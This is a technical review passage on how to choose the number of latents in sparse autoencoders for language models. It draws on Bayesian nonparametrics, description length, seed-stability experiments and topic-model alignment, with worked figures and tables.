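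Priors can also merge duplicate directions. Bhattacharya and Bhattacharya (2026), in *Bayesian Nonparametric Factor Analysis via Marginalized Dirichlet Process Column Clustering*, start with more candidate directions than they need and put a Dirichlet process on the directions themselves. Directions in the same cluster are exactly equal, so redundant ones merge, and the prior also allows a whole direction to be zero. With 500 simulated data points, the method found the correct number of factors, 5 in 50 dimensions and 10 in 100 dimensions, while an older shrinkage prior found 13 and 22. They proved that, with a fixed number of candidates, the method will not find too few factors as the data grow, but they only conjecture that it will not find too many. Their models also had far fewer factors than dimensions, whereas a typical SAE has more directions than dimensions.

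### Why the inferred number can be wrong

Biologists have used Dirichlet process mixtures to estimate how many separate populations a species has, for example from genetic samples of 216 impalas. They took the number of clusters in the data as an estimate of the number of components. *A simple example of Dirichlet process mixture inconsistency* (Miller and Harrison, 2013) shows that this method can fail even when the data come from a single normal distribution and the model uses normal components with the correct variance. As the amount of data grows, the posterior probability of a single cluster goes to zero.

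The prior's treatment of small clusters explains the result. With α = 1, the prior probability that all n points share a cluster is 1/n. The probability that one particular point is alone and the rest are together is 1/(n(n−1)). Since any of the n points could be the one alone, the probability of splitting off a single point is 1/(n−1), almost the same as for a single cluster. Splitting off a pair is about half as probable, a group of three about a third, and so on. Averaged over the possible small groups, the split fits the data about as well as a single cluster does. The odds of two clusters against one therefore grow at least as fast as a multiple of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which increases without limit.

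In *Inconsistency of Pitman-Yor process mixtures for the number of components* (2013), Miller and Harrison extend the inconsistency result to a much wider class of priors and components, including multivariate normal distributions. They don't regard the inconsistency as a defect of the Dirichlet process, which is very good at estimating the overall distribution of the data. A few tiny extra clusters hardly affect that estimate, but they make the cluster count wrong.

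*Clustering consistency with Dirichlet process mixtures* (Ascolani and Lijoi, 2022) shows that the estimated number of components can become consistent if the concentration parameter has its own prior, as it often does in practice. Miller and Harrison recommend a finite mixture with a prior on the number of components, which is consistent when the model assumes the right shape for them. But in *Mixture models with a prior on the number of components* (2015), they warn that the estimated number can be expected to grow without limit if that shape is wrong.

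In *Finite mixture models do not reliably learn the number of components*, Cai, Campbell and Broderick (2020) consider data from a distribution that finite mixtures of the chosen components can approximate as closely as desired but never match exactly. They prove that, under mild conditions that normal components satisfy, the posterior probability of every particular number of components goes to zero as the data grow. The posterior concentrates ever more tightly around the true distribution, and mixtures with at most k components can't get arbitrarily close to it, so any fixed k is eventually too small. If the analyst sets a maximum, the posterior typically concentrates at that maximum. Rousseau and Mengersen's result on emptying surplus components doesn't apply here, because it also assumes that the components have the right shape.

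Even a very small error in the assumed shape of the components can make their estimated number grow with the sample size. Cai and colleagues generated samples of up to 10,000 points from two normal distributions and replaced 1 per cent of the data with draws from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails. The estimated number of components still rose as the sample grew. They saw the same pattern when fitting a mixture of normal distributions to gene activity in mouse brain cells. The fit gave the accepted number of cell types with 100 cells, then more and more as the sample grew to 3,008.

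### Concepts that are not single directions

An SAE latent also has a fixed shape, a single direction with a variable strength. A concept that lies on a curve doesn't have this shape, but enough latents can approximate it as closely as desired. This resembles the case Cai and colleagues' theorem covers. The theorem doesn't apply here, because an SAE has no posterior distribution over dictionary sizes, but a penalty such as BIC has the same problem.

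The points on a circle from the previous section show this. With M directions, the average squared error is close to π²/(3M²). Treat this error as Gaussian noise with variance σ², and count one parameter, an angle, for each direction. BIC then selects the M that minimises

$$\frac{n\pi^2}{6\sigma^2M^2}+\frac{M}{2}\log n$$

The best M grows as the cube root of n/log n. With σ² = 0.01, BIC selects about 89 directions from 10,000 points and about 740 from 10 million, even though both samples come from the same circle. The selected size therefore depends on the amount of data as well as on the concept.

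Real activations probably include both straight and curved concepts, so a size chosen by a penalty or a prior could add an arbitrary number of pieces of curves to the count of straight directions. Researchers can check for this by repeating the selection on nested samples, such as 10 million, 100 million and a billion tokens. If the selected size keeps rising, it is not a stable count, although some of the increase may come from rare concepts that appear only in the larger samples. Allowing a latent to cover a plane or another subspace would suit some curved concepts better, but it would not remove the problem entirely, because Cai and colleagues' theorem applies to any component shape that isn't exactly right.

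### Description length for sparse codes

A different approach is to ask how many bits it takes to transmit the data with a model's help. The minimum description length (MDL) principle prefers the model with the shortest total message, including the description of the model itself. Ramírez and Sapiro (2011), in *An MDL framework for sparse coding and dictionary learning*, apply it to small patches of images. Their message for a patch y has three parts:

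$$L(y,a,D)=L(e\mid a,D)+L(a\mid D)+L(D)$$

Here D is the dictionary, a is the list of coefficients and e is the remaining error, and the receiver can rebuild the patch exactly from all three. For a patch with s active entries out of p, the sender uses log₂ p bits to send s and log₂ of "p choose s" bits to identify the active entries. Each active entry also takes one bit for its sign and some more for its size. In a typical example, identifying the active entries took more bits than sending their sizes.

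Each number in the dictionary takes about ½ log₂ n bits to encode, where n is the number of patches, because more data justify more precision. This is BIC's penalty in another form. Ramírez and Sapiro use fewer bits by predicting each pixel of a dictionary entry from its neighbours and encoding only the difference.

They choose the size by searching in either direction. The forward search starts with an empty dictionary and adds one entry at a time until the message stops getting shorter. The backward search starts with a large dictionary and removes the least-used entries. On one standard test image, the results were:

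| Search | Entries | Bits per pixel | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backward | 170 | 5.13 | 3,900 |
| Forward | 34 | 5.19 | 800 |
| Forward, with less training after each addition | 20 | 5.22 | 150 |

The largest dictionary has more than eight times as many entries as the smallest, but its message is less than 2 per cent shorter. The dictionaries also came from different searches, so the table isn't a clean comparison of sizes. Still, it suggests that the message length was nearly flat over a wide range of sizes. If so, the exact minimum means little. The method nevertheless removed noise from images about as well as an established method that needed several hand-tuned settings.

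### Description length for sparse autoencoders

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, brought MDL to SAEs. They fix a tolerance for the error, instead of transmitting the error too, and look for the SAE that meets it with the fewest bits. If each active latent needs B bits for its strength and log₂ M bits to identify it, the cost per token is at most about

$$L_0\,(B+\log_2 M)$$

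The formula leaves out the bits needed to describe the decoder, which are spread over the whole data set. A decoder of 16,384 by 768 numbers at 16 bits each takes about 200 million bits, or only 0.2 bits per token over a billion tokens.

Ayonrinde and colleagues illustrate the formula by comparing a published GPT-2 SAE with two extremes. One sends the activation vector itself at 7 bits per number. The other uses a dictionary with an entry for every possible 128-token text, so one latent is always enough.

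| Method | L0 | Dictionary size | Published bits per token | By the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 65 | 25,000 | 1,405 | 1,405 |
| Activation vector itself | – | – | 5,376 | – |
| One entry per possible text | 1 | 50,257¹²⁸ | 13,993 | 2,006 |

The last published figure, 13,993 bits, is wrong by Ayonrinde and colleagues' own formula. Identifying one entry in that enormous dictionary takes 1,999 bits and its strength takes another 7, so the total should be 2,006. A reader questioned the published figure, which multiplies the two numbers instead of adding them. The SAE still needs the fewest bits, but by a factor of 1.4 rather than 10. As Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge, the comparison also favours the SAE because its reconstruction captures only 93 per cent of the variance.

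Which extreme case is chosen matters even more than the arithmetic. A dictionary that memorised a billion activation vectors would need only 30 bits to identify an entry and 7 for the strength, or 37 bits per token. It would score better under the formula than any ordinary SAE. Sending its decoder at 7 bits per number would add 5,376 bits per token, as much as sending the vectors themselves. To rule out memorisation, researchers have to count the decoder's bits or, as Ayonrinde and colleagues recommend for small data sets, check the tolerance on test data.

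At ordinary dictionary sizes, the formula penalizes width only mildly. With B = 7, an L0 of 64 and 16,384 latents, it gives 64 × (7 + 14) = 1,344 bits. Doubling the dictionary adds one bit for every active latent, which raises the total to 1,408. The wider SAE matches the original total if it reaches the same error with an L0 of about 61. Ramírez and Sapiro's way of identifying the active entries uses fewer bits because it ignores their order, but it gives almost the same threshold, an L0 of 60.

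SAEs can easily pass this test. By Gao and colleagues' fitted law, an SAE with 32,768 latents and 128 active has about the same error as one with 290,000 latents and 32 active, but the first takes 2,816 bits and the second only about 805. Description length therefore still favours wide dictionaries with few active latents, even where the L0 is low enough to cause hedging. The tolerance doesn't prevent this, because hedging can reduce the error.

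The formula gives only an upper bound. To choose between trained SAEs, Ayonrinde and colleagues round the activations as coarsely as the tolerance allows, then sum the entropies of each latent's activations to get the description length. Each entropy is the average number of bits that an ideal code would need. A latent active on one token in a million adds only about 0.00002 bits per token, plus the bits needed to encode how strongly it activates. The method therefore mainly penalises the use of latents, so a dictionary can contain many rare ones with little penalty.

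Ayonrinde and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, using SAEs with about the same error on test images. The description length was lowest at an intermediate size, where the latents resembled pen strokes that several digits share. Narrower SAEs with a higher L0 had latents for small spots or diffuse patterns, and wider ones with a lower L0 had latents close to whole digits. This is encouraging, because a reader would probably also choose the pen-stroke latents. But MNIST is a small data set with a few obvious parts, and the researchers did not run a similar comparison on a language model.

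### Splitting and hierarchy in bits

Choosing the SAE with the minimum description length (MDL) can avoid some splitting. Ayonrinde and colleagues consider two concepts, A and B, that are either present or absent. An SAE can have a latent for each, or three latents that are never active together: one for A alone, one for B alone and one for both. The three-latent version always has a lower L0. Suppose each concept is present on 10 per cent of inputs. If the concepts are independent, the two-latent version needs 0.94 bits per input and the three-latent version 0.95, so MDL selects the two-latent version by a small margin. If they occur together on 8 per cent of inputs, the three-latent version needs only 0.69 bits, and MDL selects it instead.

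MDL works less well for hierarchies. Suppose 10 per cent of inputs mention an animal, and half of these mention a bird. If each latent is coded separately, the absorbed solution, with one latent for birds and one for all other animals, needs 0.573 bits per input. A latent for all animals and another for birds need 0.755 bits. MDL therefore favours absorption in an ordinary SAE.

Ayonrinde and colleagues point out that a better, hierarchical code would send the bird latent's state only when the animal latent is active. This code is never longer than the absorbed version, but here it is only slightly shorter, at 0.569 bits against 0.573. Their calculation also covers only latents that are on or off. If each active latent needs another 7 bits for its strength, the hierarchical version takes 1.62 bits and the absorbed one 1.27, because every bird activates two latents in the hierarchical version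 instead of one. A hierarchical code helps only if the child's strength takes few bits to send given the parent's.

### Variational autoencoders: a prior on each latent

All these methods try to choose M. Baker and Li (2025), in *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether a prior could instead control how finely the latents divide concepts, with M left unchanged. In a variational SAE, the encoder produces a mean μ and a variance σ² for each latent and draws the activation at random from that normal distribution. The loss includes a penalty, with coefficient β, for departing from a standard normal prior. The noise limits how much information a latent can carry to about

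$$\tfrac12\log\!\left(1+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\mu)}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Baker and Li hoped that the noise would blur the distinctions between nearly identical latents and so favour more general ones.

This approach didn't work. Existing implementations fix the variance at one and add no noise, which reduces the penalty to half the sum of the squared means and makes the model a TopK SAE with an L2 penalty. Baker and Li found no measurable difference between the two once they had matched five implementation details. An L2 penalty doesn't favour general latents either. Splitting an activation equally between two identical latents halves the penalty, so it tends to encourage duplicates.

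With the noise on, explained variance fell from 0.90 to 0.33. Removing the penalty recovered only 4 per cent of the drop, so the noise itself was responsible. In a TopK SAE, the difference between the last activation kept and the first one dropped is usually tiny. For almost all tokens, even the smallest noise the implementation allowed was at least about 80 times this difference. When the same SAE processed the same token twice, the two sets of active latents overlapped little more than random sets would. SAEs with a learned activation threshold activated more consistent sets of latents, but their L0 ranged from 122 to 331 when the target was 256.

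Baker and Li suggest adding noise to the decision about which latents are active, or using a prior that gives positive probability to an activation of exactly zero. Their experiments used a single dictionary of 2,048 latents on one layer of a very small language model, so they don't show whether a better-designed prior could make the choice of M matter less.

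## Testing whether features return when training is repeated

SAE training starts from random weights, and none of the scores or penalties described so far shows how much the resulting dictionary depends on those weights. Researchers can test this by training several SAEs of the same size from different random weights and counting the latents that recur across runs. Statisticians have long used the same idea to choose the number of clusters in a dataset. An algorithm given too many clusters has to split real groups arbitrarily, and one given too few has to merge distinct groups. These splits and merges could change from run to run, so the right number of clusters should give the most repeatable result.

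### Repeating a topic model

Greene, O'Callaghan and Cunningham (2014), in *How Many Topics?*, turned this idea into a procedure for topic models:

1. Draw 100 random samples of the documents, each containing 80 per cent of the collection.
2. For each K, fit a reference model to the whole collection and another model to each sample.
3. Represent every topic by its 20 top words, in order.
4. Pair the topics of each sample's model with those of the reference model so that the word lists agree as well as possible overall, and average the agreement over the pairs.
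5. Average the result over the samples and look for values of K where it peaks.

To compare two lists, they count the words that appear in both and divide by the number that appear in either. They do this for the first word alone, then the first two words, and so on, and average the ratios. Their example uses two lists of five words:

| Depth | Added to list 1 | Added to list 2 | In both | In either | Ratio |
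|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | album | sport | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | music | best | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | best | win | 1 | 5 | 0.200 |
| 4 | award | medal | 1 | 7 | 0.143 |
| 5 | win | award | 3 | 7 | 0.429 |

The average is only 0.154, although the complete lists share three of their seven distinct words, because the lists differ at the top, where "album" and "sport" show what each topic is about. To compare two models, a standard method, the Hungarian algorithm, finds the best pairing of their topics. In an example with three topics per model, the paired topics score 0.50, 0.50 and 0.61, so the models' agreement, the mean of these scores, is 0.54.

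Greene and colleagues used nonnegative matrix factorisation to fit topics to eight collections that already had category labels, trying values of K from 2 to 12. On BBC news articles from five categories, stability peaked at five. On articles from six sections of the *Guardian*, it peaked at six and also at three, where books, fashion and music formed a single topic. Stability had no clear peak on a set of randomly generated documents.

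Other peaks in stability were misleading. Several collections scored highly at K = 2, usually because one small, distinctive topic kept returning and the other topic contained everything else. On one set of Wikipedia pages, K = 5 scored 0.87 even though one of the five topics mixed opera, horse racing and cars. Stability can also dip when K matches the number of labelled categories. Topics from *New York Times* articles in four categories were unstable at K = 4 because sport often, but not always, split into baseball and basketball.

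### When the wrong number is stable

Ben-David, von Luxburg and Pál, in *A Sober Look at Clustering Stability* (2006), explain why a poor choice of K can be perfectly repeatable. They study algorithms such as k-means, which places K centres to minimise the average squared distance from each point to its nearest centre. Whether or not K is right, an algorithm that approaches the optimum becomes completely stable as the data grow if the best solution for the whole distribution is unique, but stays unstable if there are several best solutions and a symmetry of the data turns one into another.

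For example, points spread evenly between 0 and 1 have no clusters, yet every k is stable because the best solution is always to cut the interval into k equal pieces. Now suppose half the points are spread evenly between 0 and 4 and the other half between 12 and 16. With k = 3, the algorithm has to split one of the two groups, and either split is equally good, so the result is unstable. If the first group instead has 49 per cent of the points, splitting the second group gives an average squared distance of 0.823 and splitting the first gives 0.843. The optimum is now unique, so k = 3 becomes stable, although the data still have two obvious clusters.

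These results assume unlimited data. With a limited sample, instability can also arise because several solutions are nearly optimal and the algorithm may choose any of them, or because the optimiser is poor. A poor optimiser made Lancichinetti and colleagues' LDA runs unstable at the correct K, where they found the right ten languages only a fifth of the time. Ben-David and von Luxburg (2008) later showed that without strong assumptions about the data, nobody can guarantee how close the stability measured on a sample is to its long-run value.

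The same problem arises for SAEs. In the earlier base64 example, the best one-latent dictionary hedges and the best three-latent dictionary splits. Each optimum is unique, so every run that reaches it finds the same latents, even though neither dictionary has a latent for base64 alone.

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar theorem for two SAEs trained on different amounts of data. The SAEs learn the same latents in the limit if they have the same objective, their samples represent the same distribution, training reaches the optimum, and the optimal dictionary is unique up to the order of its latents. The theorem does not require the SAEs to have the right number of latents.

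### Matching latents between two runs

Two SAEs can contain the same latents in a different order, so researchers have to pair up the latents before comparing the SAEs. The usual measure is the cosine similarity between decoder directions, which is 1 for identical directions and close to 0 for most unrelated ones in a high-dimensional space.

Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, use a strict rule for counting a feature as shared. They pair features with the Hungarian algorithm, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. The two pairings must agree, and both similarities must be at least 0.7 (an angle of about 45 degrees). EleutherAI, their research group, reported in a blog post about the same work that this threshold excluded over 99 per cent of the features on which the two pairings disagreed.

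Two seeds shared only 30 per cent of their features with a dictionary of about 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, and 42 per cent with one of 32,768 latents on the much smaller model Pythia-160M. These SAEs differ in both model and size, but Paulo and Belrose also varied the size on Pythia-160M alone, and wider dictionaries overlapped less. Overlap also fell as the number of active latents, k, rose. Absorption is worse when fewer latents are active, so they doubt that it is the main cause of the disagreement. ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs. Across nine SAEs, about 35 per cent of the latents in any one had no counterpart in the other eight, though many of these still had clear explanations.

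The overlap may decline with dictionary size partly because the larger dictionaries were trained too little. Paulo and Belrose found that longer training increased the overlap, but they trained every size on the same 8 billion tokens, and larger dictionaries need more. Ghosh and colleagues used the same strict rule to compare BatchTopK SAEs for Gemma 2 2B with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. The share of matching latents was 2 per cent after 5 million tokens, 17 per cent after 25 million and 29 per cent after 50 million, while reconstruction was already close to the reference. Two of the three example pairs they list have the same index in both SAEs, which suggests that the runs started from the same random weights. Runs with different seeds might agree even less.

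Published stability figures are hard to compare because they measure different things. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, report a consistency of 0.80 for TopK SAEs on language-model activations. This is an average similarity over matched pairs, so it can't be compared directly with the 30 per cent, which is a share above a threshold. If 60 per cent of pairs had a similarity of 0.95 and the rest 0.575, the average would be 0.80 and the share above 0.7 would be 60 per cent. Whether features are matched by direction or by activation may matter less. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) ranked several methods by consistency on an image model and got the same order either way.

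### How often each latent returns

An overall percentage doesn't show which latents to trust. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measure the stability of each latent separately. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and k = 64, and changed only the initial weights. For latent i in one of them, the reappearance probability is

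$$\hat p_i=\frac{1}{95}\sum_{s=1}^{95}\mathbf{1}\Big\{\max_j\cos\big(e_i,e_j^{(s)}\big)\ge 0.7\Big\}$$

Here eᵢ is the latent's decoder direction and eⱼ⁽ˢ⁾ is the direction of latent j in the s-th other SAE. The formula gives the share of the other SAEs that contain a similar latent. A latent is stable if this share is at least 0.95 (at least 91 of the 95 SAEs) and unstable if it is at most 0.05 (four or fewer). Several latents may match the same latent in another SAE, but one-to-one matching gave nearly identical results. The average share was about 0.75, with many latents near one, a smaller group near zero and relatively few in between.

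The two groups differed in several ways:

| | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens on which a latent is active | 0.44% | 0.18% |
| Automatic explanations containing "substring" | 11.3% | 38.9% |
| Automatic explanations containing "phrase" | 32.0% | 4.1% |
| Effective dimensions, out of 768 | about 620 | 450 to 500 |

A typical unstable latent was active on words beginning with "wr", and a typical stable one on "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. Gerasimov and colleagues also switched off random sets of unstable and stable latents, with four unstable latents for every stable one. The unstable sets were more active in total, but removing them harmed reconstruction and the model's predictions much less.

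The last row of the table shows how many dimensions the latents' directions spread over. Unstable latents occupy a smaller part of the space than stable ones, and this part is similar from seed to seed. The main directions of one SAE's unstable latents accounted for another SAE's unstable latents nearly as well as the second SAE's own main directions did. Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that the SAEs often find the same region but divide it up differently. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) likewise predicts that initialisation will affect agreement on single directions more than agreement on the subspaces that contain them.

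They built an artificial example to show how this could happen, with 80 directions scattered through a 32-dimensional space and 20 more confined to a single plane. Each input was the sum of eight of these 100 directions. SAEs trained on these inputs recovered the 80 scattered directions in almost every run. Latents matched to the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the subspace they covered was more similar across seeds than expected by chance.

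The example shows that the mechanism is possible, but its artificial subspace had only two of 32 dimensions, while the unstable latents in GPT-2 spread over more than half of the available dimensions. Confinement to a plane also doesn't fully explain the artificial result. If 20 latents were spread evenly around a plane, each would be within nine degrees of a latent from any other run, and almost all would count as matched. Many of the learned latents must therefore have pointed partly out of the plane or bunched together within it.

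Stability does separate structure that the model has learned from structure that the SAE can find anywhere. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the stable share collapsed, even though many latents still received plausible explanations. (The section on judging latents by their meaning returns to such explanations.)

Other training choices also changed the share of stable latents at a fixed dictionary size. Raising k from 32 to 80 lowered the stable share from 62 to 50 per cent. An L1 SAE with an L0 of 62 had 81 per cent stable latents but explained only 83 per cent of the variance, against 89 per cent for TopK at k = 64. The unstable share fell at first with longer training, then levelled off at around 8 per cent by 10 billion tokens.

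### The same measurement at three sizes

Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the measurement with 16,384, 32,768 and 65,536 latents on three language models. The table gives the percentage of latents in each group.

| Model and layer | Unstable, 16,384 | Unstable, 32,768 | Unstable, 65,536 | Stable, 16,384 | Stable, 32,768 | Stable, 65,536 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 4 | 21.9 | 16.1 | 8.8 | 33.9 | 35.6 | 38.7 |
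| GPT-2, 7 | 8.0 | 6.6 | 5.1 | 44.7 | 44.0 | 43.2 |
| GPT-2, 10 | 3.1 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 48.4 | 47.0 | 43.3 |
| Pythia-160M, 4 | 13.6 | 10.9 | 4.9 | 42.1 | 55.8 | 63.4 |
| Pythia-160M, 7 | 6.2 | 9.6 | 46.8 | 51.3 | 56.9 | 31.6 |
| Pythia-160M, 10 | 6.4 | 7.7 | 11.4 | 46.1 | 52.7 | 45.6 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 7 | 4.2 | 2.7 | 2.1 | 65.3 | 64.7 | 58.8 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 12 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 56.3 | 54.8 | 48.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 18 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 68.1 | 62.9 | 50.9 |

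No dictionary size is best in every case. The share of unstable features falls from the smallest dictionary to the largest in four rows and rises in five. In all three models, it falls in the earliest layer and rises in the latest.

The dictionary size with the lowest share of unstable latents may not be the one with the highest share of stable latents. In layer 7 of GPT-2, the unstable share falls from 8.0 per cent in the smallest dictionary to 5.1 per cent in the largest, but the stable share also falls, from 44.7 to 43.2 per cent. Both fall because the share of latents that return in only some runs rises.

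In layer 7 of Pythia-160M, the unstable share jumps from 9.6 to 46.8 per cent at the last doubling of dictionary size. Such an abrupt change in one layer of one model looks more like a training failure than a limit on the useful size. Many dead latents could cause it, for example, because latents that have learned nothing would not be expected to match across seeds. SAEs of every size were also trained on the default 1 billion tokens, although by Gao and colleagues' estimates the largest would need about two and a half times as many as the smallest.

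In layer 7 of GPT-2, the number of stable latents almost doubles with each increase in dictionary size, from about 7,300 to 14,400 and then to 28,300, even though the stable share falls slightly. The number of unstable latents also rises, from about 1,300 to 3,300.

### Predicting stability from one run

Repeating the training at every size is expensive. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether a single run contains enough information to predict which latents will return. They trained TopK SAEs with 8,192 latents on Pythia-70M, using three seeds, and called a latent stable if it matched in both of the other runs and unstable if it matched in neither. They left out the latents in between and those that were hardly ever active. A simple classifier then used six statistics for each latent:

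- how often it is active
- how strong its activation is when it is active
- how much the reconstruction error rises without it
- the length of its encoder direction
- its encoder bias
- the average cosine similarity between its decoder direction and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary, which they call neighbour crowding

At k = 64, the classifier reached an AUROC of 0.869, so it would rank a random stable latent above a random unstable one 87 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Activation frequency alone gave 0.610 and crowding alone 0.816. Lim and colleagues had expected isolated latents to be the most stable, because every seed should find a direction that stands alone, but latents in crowded regions returned more often.

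A crowded latent might seem stable only because another nearby latent passes the threshold. Lim and colleagues checked this by comparing activations. Stable latents and their matches were active on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, while the correlation with the second-best match was at most 0.03, so the matches seem to be real. Crowding may still have drawbacks, because split latents also have similar directions and the objective can produce the same split in every run.

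The classifier worked almost as well on two larger Pythia models. On GPT-2 it scored 0.772 after Lim and colleagues rescaled the statistics to that model, but only 0.414 without rescaling, which is worse than guessing. A classifier trained on SAEs at 50 million tokens also lost much of its accuracy at 1 billion. Lim and colleagues always used 16 latents per dimension, so we don't know whether a classifier trained at one expansion factor works at another. For now, a sweep needs repeated runs at each size, or at least at a few sizes.

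Their experiments also show that stability can fall sharply at a high L0. The stable share was 64 per cent at k = 64, 56 per cent at k = 128 and 3 per cent at k = 256. At k = 256, 69 per cent of the latents were dead, but even among the live ones only about 16 per cent were stable. Adjusting the similarity threshold didn't close the gap. The activation vectors had 512 dimensions, so 256 active latents per token is half the number of dimensions. With that many active, sparsity restricts the SAE very little, and many different dictionaries can probably reconstruct the activations about equally well.

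### Reading a stability curve

Plotting stability against dictionary size is most useful as a warning. If few latents return at some size, claims about individual latents in that dictionary depend on the seed. The plot doesn't show the cause, since short training, a high L0, dead latents and excessive width can all lower stability. The earlier precautions about L0 and training length therefore apply here.

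A rising curve is also ambiguous, because the share of latents that return can rise when the number of live latents falls. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) added a penalty on the weights of TopK SAEs for Pythia-70M. The share of live latents that returned under the strict rule rose from below 2 per cent to about 35 per cent. But at k = 40 the number of live latents fell from 16,384 to 1,699, so the number that returned rose only from fewer than 330 to about 600. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that the penalty works largely by selecting a smaller dictionary, but they did not train an ordinary SAE with about 1,700 latents to check. Plotting the number of stable latents beside their share would at least make such a change visible.

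The matching threshold can also make arbitrary latents look stable. In the earlier example of points spread evenly around a circle, rotating a dictionary of M evenly spaced latents doesn't change the error, so the latents' directions are arbitrary. But if M is four or more, every latent is within 45 degrees of a latent in any other run. Their cosine similarity is therefore at least 0.707, which passes the 0.7 threshold. Wider dictionaries could look more stable because they fill such regions more densely. Covering a region takes far more latents when it has many dimensions, so this mainly affects concepts with only a few dimensions. Lim and colleagues' comparison of activations is a good safeguard, and repeating the analysis with a threshold of 0.9 would also help.

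Even a fair stability curve can't identify the number of concepts, because splitting and hedging also look stable when they happen the same way in every run. The curve's peaks can still suggest sizes worth examining, as they did for the *Guardian* corpus.

Repeated training is more informative for choosing individual latents. Whatever the dictionary size, a researcher can check whether an interesting latent returns in a few other runs. Gerasimov and colleagues also built a new dictionary from the latents that returned most often. They pooled the latents from several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, kept the top 16,384, and trained the result briefly. The new dictionary had far fewer unstable latents than an ordinary SAE and explained almost as much variance. Some of the chosen latents became less stable during the final training, which suggests that unstable directions still help with reconstruction.

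## Matching a small dictionary to a large one

Matching latents one to one makes sense for two SAEs of the same size. Matching a dictionary of 16,384 latents to one of 65,536 this way leaves three quarters of the larger dictionary unmatched, whatever those latents respond to. Some may be parts of a latent in the smaller dictionary, some may be copies, and others may be new. Telling these apart requires a method that lets a latent match several others or none. Topic modellers developed two such methods for comparing models with different numbers of topics, and SAE researchers have since developed similar ones.

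### Comparing topics with a list of concepts

Chuang, Gupta and colleagues (2013), in *Topic Model Diagnostics*, compared 10,000 topic models with 200 concepts supplied by experts. Chuang (2013), in *Designing Visual Text Analysis Methods to Support Sensemaking and Modeling*, describes the method in full. It builds a table with a row for every concept and a column for every topic. Each entry is the probability that a person shown both would call them equivalent, which Chuang estimated from 1,000 human judgements on 167 pairs of topics. Four scores follow from the table:

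- A topic's junk score is the probability that it matches no concept.
- Its fused score is the probability that it matches two or more.
- A concept's missing score is the probability that no topic matches it.
- Its repeated score is the probability that two or more topics do.

In Chuang's example, a topic has probabilities of 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1 of matching three concepts. If the matches are independent, the topic's junk score, the probability that it matches none of them, is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.144. The probability that it matches exactly one is 0.628. The remaining 0.228 is its fused score, the probability that it matches more than one.

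Accidental matches add up quickly in such a table. If each of 100 topics has a 1 per cent chance of matching a concept by accident, the chance of at least one accidental match is 63 per cent. Chuang therefore estimates how many matches would occur by chance and removes them. This precaution is even more important when comparing SAE dictionaries, which each have thousands of latents.

The effect of a larger K depended on LDA's priors. With one setting, the models found up to 75 per cent of the concepts, but coverage hardly improved beyond 10 topics. The number of concepts with exactly one matching topic peaked at 18 topics. Further topics mostly repeated concepts already found, and from about 40 topics on, more and more of them fused several concepts. With another setting, coverage peaked at eight topics and never exceeded 40 per cent. Increasing K beyond about 15 only produced more junk topics.

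If a concept on the reference list is missing from a model, it may be one that word counts can't identify at any K. Chuang asked researchers in information visualisation to describe their field, and 28 concepts came up in at least three of their answers. Even an encoding based on the researchers' own terms could distinguish only 61 per cent of these concepts.

Nobody has a list of expert concepts for a language model, but a smaller dictionary can take its place. A repeated row means a split or a duplicate, a fused column means a merger, and a missing row means a latent has vanished. A column without a match is harder to interpret, because it could be noise or a concept that the smaller dictionary lacked.

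### Following topics as K rises

Fukuyama, Sankaran and Symul (2021), in *Multiscale Analysis of Count Data through Topic Alignment*, do without an outside list and compare a series of models with one another. They fit LDA to the same documents at each K and link topic v in one model to topic v′ in another with the weight

$$w(v,v')=\sum_i \gamma_i(v)\,\gamma_i(v')$$

where γᵢ(v) is the share of document i that comes from topic v. Two topics have a high weight if they are prominent in the same documents. Dividing by the total weight leaving v gives the share of v that flows to v′, and dividing by the total arriving at v′ gives the share of v′ that comes from v.

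Two scores summarise these flows. Fukuyama and colleagues call the first one coherence, though it measures whether a topic persists across models, not whether its top words make sense together. Coherence is high if a topic sends most of its weight to one topic in each other model and supplies most of that topic's weight. The second score, refinement, is high if a topic's descendants have no other parent. Suppose a sport topic sends 60 per cent of its weight to a football topic and 40 per cent to a tennis topic, and neither receives weight from any other topic. The sport topic has the maximum refinement, but its link to football contributes only 0.6 to its coherence. High refinement with low coherence therefore indicates that a topic splits.

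Fukuyama and colleagues also join closely linked topics into paths and count the paths at each K. In 200 simulated data sets with five true topics, the count usually levelled off at five, and the extra topics scored low on both measures. On data with no topics, the number of paths kept rising. Held-out perplexity never got worse beyond five topics, although its curve usually bent there.

In another simulation, two of the five bacterial communities each had two versions that shared most of their species. At K = 5, the model merged the versions. At K = 6 and 7 it began to separate them, and the alignment showed that the similar pairs descended from single topics. The perplexity curve did not show this. On real samples of vaginal bacteria from 135 people, the alignment suggested 12 topics, two of them possibly spurious. It also suggested a useful coarser description with seven topics, two of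 which were mixtures that the finer model separated.

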